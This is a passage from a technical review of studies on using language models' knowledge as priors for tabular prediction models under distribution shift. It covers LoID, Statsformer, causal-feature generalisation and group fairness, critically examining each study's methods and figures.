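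But part of that knowledge came from the researchers, whose prompts included hints about the expected signs and, for some datasets, the relative sizes of the main effects. The diabetes prompt said that glucose was the strongest single predictor and that body mass index should have a smaller positive coefficient. The placebo tests show that correct signs help, but not that the language models would have supplied them without hints. The exact sizes and the degrees of confidence came from the models. Repeating the experiment without the hints would show how much the models contributed.

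### Better estimates or better transfer?

If a language model's knowledge corrects a spurious feature, it should help more on the target population than on new rows from the source. Langseth and colleagues compared the two gains on one division of the data:

| Dataset | Gain on new source rows | Gain on target rows |
|---|---|---|
| Boston Housing | 13.2% | 11.2% |
| Heart Disease | 1.7% | 1.0% |
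| Diabetes | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| Cancer | 0.1% | 3.9% |

On three of the four datasets, the prior helped at least as much within the source population as outside it. These datasets had only 242 to 316 source rows for 7 to 18 columns, so chance had a large effect on the coefficients. The prior reduces this noise by pulling the coefficients towards sensible values, which improves predictions for both populations. This benefit has little to do with the difference between the populations.

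Only the Cancer dataset shows the pattern expected from correcting a spurious relation. Its 1,106 rows were enough to estimate the coefficients for the South reliably, so the prior added almost nothing there, but it did improve predictions for the rest of the country. The 3.9% gain comes from a single split of the data, and the average gain over 50 splits was 2.4%.

The comparison is less conclusive for the two medical datasets. Their figures match the gains in AUC, which the prior barely changed on Heart Disease. The prior improved log loss more on that dataset, and the same comparison for log loss could give a different result.

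Adult should also have been a good test, because with 27,124 rows there is little noise for a prior to reduce. But cross-validation set λ so low that the prior had no effect. The language models may have had no useful information about income outside the private sector. However, cross-validation on private-sector workers would also have given a low λ if the prior made predictions slightly worse for them and better for everyone else, so the result doesn't show which explanation is right.

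Cross-validation was also poor at choosing among priors. The twelve variants and four ways of using them gave 48 candidates per dataset. On Boston Housing, the worst candidate raised the squared error by 2.3% and the best lowered it by 11.2%. On Cancer, results ranged from 2.9% worse to 6.1% better. The candidates with the best source scores improved results by only 2.7% on Boston Housing and 2.1% on Cancer. A researcher who tried only one model and one kind of prior could easily have concluded that language models' knowledge is very helpful or that it is harmful.

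### Beliefs read from token probabilities

A language model's beliefs are also visible in the probabilities it gives to the next word. Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Know but Don't Say*, use this in a method called LoID. The model reads an unfinished sentence such as "The impact of age on risk of stroke is", and the researchers compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. If P⁺ and P⁻ are these probabilities, then

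expected coefficient = average of log(P⁺ / P⁻) over ten phrasings

For example, probabilities of 0.12 and 0.03 give log 4, or 1.39. The standard deviation across phrasings serves as the uncertainty, and both numbers go into a Bayesian regression. The wording is a weakness because a "positive" impact on the risk of stroke can mean either a higher risk or a good effect on the patient.

The experiments used four older open-weight models: Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-14B, Gemma-2-27B and Gemma-3-27B. For each of 15 datasets, the researchers removed some of the training rows, such as diabetes patients with high glucose, and tested on a random sample of the whole population. They measured how much of the lost performance LoID recovered. On a kidney disease dataset, a regression trained on rows from the whole population had an AUC of 0.993 and one trained on the skewed rows had 0.822. LoID reached 0.901,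 recovering 46% of the loss.

LoID's average recovery over the 15 datasets was 42%, compared with 18% for a prior centred on zero. But the 42% counts every loss as zero, and it falls to about 34% if losses count in full. On a bank's marketing data, for example, LoID lowered the AUC from 0.780 to 0.652, a recovery of −131%.

The researchers used four of the datasets to choose the model and the number of phrasings. The average on the other eleven was 41%, so this tuning does not explain the result. But the method is fragile. Using 15 phrasings instead of ten lowered the AUC for predicting strokes from 0.69 to 0.39, which is worse than guessing.

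Some of the skewed training sets are also puzzling. The highest recovery on a yes/no label, 84% on Adult, started from an AUC of only 0.414, although the training rows supposedly excluded only people under 28. For a concrete-strength dataset, one description says the training rows were the mixes with the most cement, while another says those mixes were removed.

LoID failed when general knowledge did not fit the local situation. For one power plant, the model's estimates of effects had plausible directions, such as hot weather lowering output, but the wrong sizes. LoID's squared error was 510, compared with 24 when the prior was centred on zero. For the bank data, the model had little basis for estimating how the details of one telephone campaign would affect sales.

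Rezaeimanesh and colleagues also give an example of a spurious relation in private data on 508 patients with head and neck cancer. Of the patients whose cancer returned, 88% did not use marijuana, compared with 74% of the others. A regression could therefore make marijuana appear to protect against recurrence, contrary to medical evidence. A language model's prior could correct this error.

Correcting the coefficient for marijuana use probably isn't why LoID raised the AUC on these patients from 0.542 to 0.696. The test rows came from the same 508 patients, so marijuana use probably predicted the outcome there too, and correcting its coefficient would have made the predictions worse. By the definition used here, marijuana use would be a spurious feature only if the target population were patients elsewhere for whom the relation doesn't hold.

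### The same models answering directly

These experiments test a language model's knowledge but not how the model uses it when given labelled rows in a prompt, because the regression sets how much weight the knowledge gets. When a model learns from examples in a prompt, it has to weigh its knowledge against the examples itself, and the experiments with scientific laws showed that examples can lead a model to depart from what it has already learned.

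One comparison by Rezaeimanesh and colleagues comes closer to this question. Using a method called LLMProcesses, they put up to 50 of the skewed training rows in the prompt and had the same language models predict the labels directly. LoID did better on 13 of the 15 datasets. These are AUCs for five of them:

| Dataset | Regression on skewed rows | Direct prediction | LoID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.414 | 0.731 | 0.745 |
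| Cervical cancer | 0.440 | 0.658 | 0.681 |
| Blood donation | 0.572 | 0.516 | 0.663 |
| Kidney disease | 0.822 | 0.590 | 0.901 |
| Diabetes | 0.883 | 0.502 | 0.906 |

Direct prediction beat the plain regression on all five datasets with numerical labels, but on only two of the ten with yes/no labels. The researchers conclude that the models have learned the relations but can't use them to make predictions. On the diabetes dataset, direct prediction was no better than guessing, even though the table includes blood glucose.

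The scoring may explain part of this. The method sampled 50 answers per row and kept the median, so a 40% and a 1% chance of diabetes would usually both become "no". If one label is rare, nearly every prediction is the same, and the AUC is close to 0.5 whatever probabilities the model assigns. Using the model's probabilities for the two labels would have avoided the problem. The plain regression could also learn from more rows than would fit in the prompt.

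The comparison also does not show that the skewed rows misled the models. To test this, the researchers would have to repeat the direct predictions with rows from the whole population, and with no rows at all. If a model did well with representative rows and badly with skewed ones, the skew would be the likely cause. An AUC near 0.5 on its own suggests that the model made little use of any column, not that it followed a spurious one.

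### Checking a prior against the source data

The power plant example shows that a wrong prior can be worse than none, so it seems sensible to check a language model's beliefs against data before using them. Zhang, Sagan and colleagues do this with a method called Statsformer in *Learning When to Trust LLM Priors* (2026). A language model gives each column a relevance score *v*, and Statsformer raises that score to a power α of 0, 1 or 2 to get the column's weight. With α = 0, all columns count equally. If two columns have scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the ratio of their weights is 9 to 1 with α = 1 and 81 to 1 with α = 2.

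Statsformer trains four standard kinds of model at each setting and combines their predictions, weighting each model by how well it predicts rows left out of its training. The candidates always include a version without a prior, so a useless prior should receive little weight. Zhang and colleagues prove that the combined model is at least as good as the best weighted mixture of the candidates, apart from a statistical error that shrinks as rows are added.

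The prior, using scores from OpenAI's 2025 model o3, reduced errors by 0% to 4.6% on six of the seven datasets with class labels, and by 26% on the seventh, which had 189 leukaemia patients and 1,000 genes. When the researchers inverted the scores, so that the least relevant columns got the highest weights, the method performed about as well as it did without a prior.

However, the proof and the experiments assume that new rows come from the same population as the training rows. If the new population differs, this check can reject correct knowledge, just as cross-validation can prefer clinic site to glucose. A prior that favours glucose would then make predictions worse on the held-out rows, so Statsformer would discount it. The method protects users from priors that are wrong about the training population, but it can't identify a prior that is right only about the new one.

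### A few labelled rows from the target

Labelled rows from the target population contain the missing information, and Zeng and colleagues found that even a few can help. They wrote each census row as text and used a language model, e5-Mistral-7B-Instruct, to convert it into 4,096 numbers that represent its meaning. They then trained a small neural network on 20,000 such rows from the source state to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, whether they had stayed at the same address for a year, and whether they had public health insurance.

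The researchers compared 22 methods and counted how often this method came first among the pairs of states where the winner led by more than one point. It won in 85% of those pairs for income, 78% for address and 45% for insurance. After further training on 32 labelled rows from the target state, it won in 86%, 86% and 56%. The extra training helped most where the relation had changed most. For insurance, it raised the F1 score by 5.4 points on the 500 pairs with the greatest concept shift and by 1.2 points on average over all pairs.

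Even the networks without extra training benefited from some target data, because the researchers used another 32 labelled target rows to choose those networks' settings. Written background knowledge was less reliable than labelled rows. Adding Wikipedia descriptions of each state's economy improved the predictions for insurance but worsened those for address.

Zeng and colleagues also gave GPT-4o mini 32 labelled target rows in its prompt, and it did much worse than the trained network. GPT-4o mini is now obsolete, and the network had also learned from 20,000 source rows, so we can't infer much from this comparison about what a current model could do with a few target rows.

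The odds calculation for glucose and clinic site suggests that such rows could make a large difference. Suppose the two features disagree on 16 of 32 target rows, and 14 of those 16 labels follow glucose. If each row changes the odds by a factor of only 1.5, about as much as for the stronger models in the formula tasks, the net effect is a factor of about 130 in favour of glucose, enough to overturn odds of 19 to 1 for clinic site. Nobody has yet run this test on a language model.

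### Robust features need not be causal

Many researchers expect causes to be the features that generalise, because a cause should have the same effect wherever it occurs. In 2024, Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 tables about health, work, education and politics, using published research to sort the columns. For diabetes, they counted education, past smoking, sex and marital status as causal, and obesity, diet and exercise as arguably causal, because diabetes also affects them. They counted high blood pressure and heart disease as anti-causal, meaning that diabetes contributes to them.

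Models trained on all the columns were the most accurate on both the source and the target in all 16 tasks, within the margin of error. On seven tasks, models limited to the causal columns did little more than predict the most common label. Adding anti-causal columns to the causal ones improved predictions on the target in all five tasks that had any. The researchers also tried 500 random selections of columns per task, and almost none beat the full set. The exceptions were in a task about whether students would answer a question correctly, where leaving out the skill the question tested helped, although that skill is clearly a cause.

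Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) object in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* that many of the supposedly causal columns were unstable. In the income data, the relation of birthplace and race to income changed considerably between populations, while many non-causal columns hardly changed. A cause has a stable effect only if the table also includes the other causes it interacts with or depends on, which is rare. Nastl and Hardt similarly say that their results do not contradict causal theory, but show that its assumptions seldom hold in tables like these.

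Machlanski and colleagues also show when causal features win. In their artificial data, the label is

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise

where x is the causal column and r stands for several non-causal ones. In the source, s = 1. If s is still 1 in the target, a model with all columns does better, and if s becomes −1, the model with only x does.

A short calculation gives the point where the two are equal. Suppose the columns are independent and there are enough source rows to learn the coefficients exactly. If the noise has variance 1 and b·r has variance B, the model with all columns has a mean squared error of 1 + (1 − s)²B in the target, and the model with only x has 1 + s²B. With B = 1, this gives:

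| Value of s in the target | Error with all columns | Error with the causal column only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 | 5 | 2 |

Leaving out the non-causal columns helps only if those columns lose more than half of their effect. This fits the finding that models with all columns did best on most real tables. Nastl and Hardt mention two tasks where causal methods may still be useful: predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital, and predicting hospital deaths after a change in the records system.

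A researcher who treated every non-causal column as spurious would mark a language model down for using high blood pressure to predict diabetes, even though that column improves predictions in new populations. Telling a model to use only causal columns would probably make it less accurate on most tables.

### Stereotypes as prior knowledge

Language models also learn stereotypes from text, and these can influence predictions about people just as medical knowledge influences predictions about patients. *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning* (Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined how predictions of income, credit risk and public health coverage differed between men and women. It tested Llama 3, Mistral, Mixtral and Claude Sonnet models that newer ones have since overtaken.

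Their main measure is demographic parity, the lower group's share of positive predictions divided by the higher group's. If a model predicts a high income for 23% of women and 35% of men, the ratio is 0.66, and equal shares would give 1. The researchers tried four remedies:

- A language model rewrote an instruction about fairness 100 times, using the parity scores of earlier versions as feedback.
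- Training adjusted 50 artificial tokens at the start of the prompt, with a penalty for unequal predictions.
- The prompt included labelled examples chosen to encourage equal predictions.
- The model reviewed a batch of its own predictions and changed some of them if the groups differed too much.

They report that these methods improved parity while keeping overall performance high. However, they chose the best instructions partly by parity on the test rows, so parity on new rows may be somewhat lower. In earlier work they cite, flipping the examples' labels reduced bias but made predictions much less accurate, and simply balancing the examples by group and label did not help.

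Demographic parity measures something different from robustness. If men earn more than women in both the source and the target population, sex is a robust predictor of income, and a model that uses it may be more accurate, but using sex to decide who gets a loan can still be unfair. A stereotype that is false in the target population makes predictions both unfair and less accurate.

The Boston Housing data contain a real example of this conflict. One of the original columns is based on the share of Black residents, and Langseth and colleagues removed it for ethical reasons. The language models' coefficients reduced the squared error on older housing by 11.5% with the column and by 7.9% without it. About a third of the benefit depended on that column, so anyone judging by accuracy alone would have had reason to keep it.

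Example rows may not correct a stereotype either. If a bank turned down most women in the past, its records match a model's prejudice about who deserves credit, and more rows from the same bank strengthen that prejudice. A model may still use sex even if it gives men and women equal shares of positive predictions, since differences in other columns can cancel the effect. A more direct test is to change only the entry for sex in each query row and compare how often the prediction changes with how often it changes after harmless rewording.
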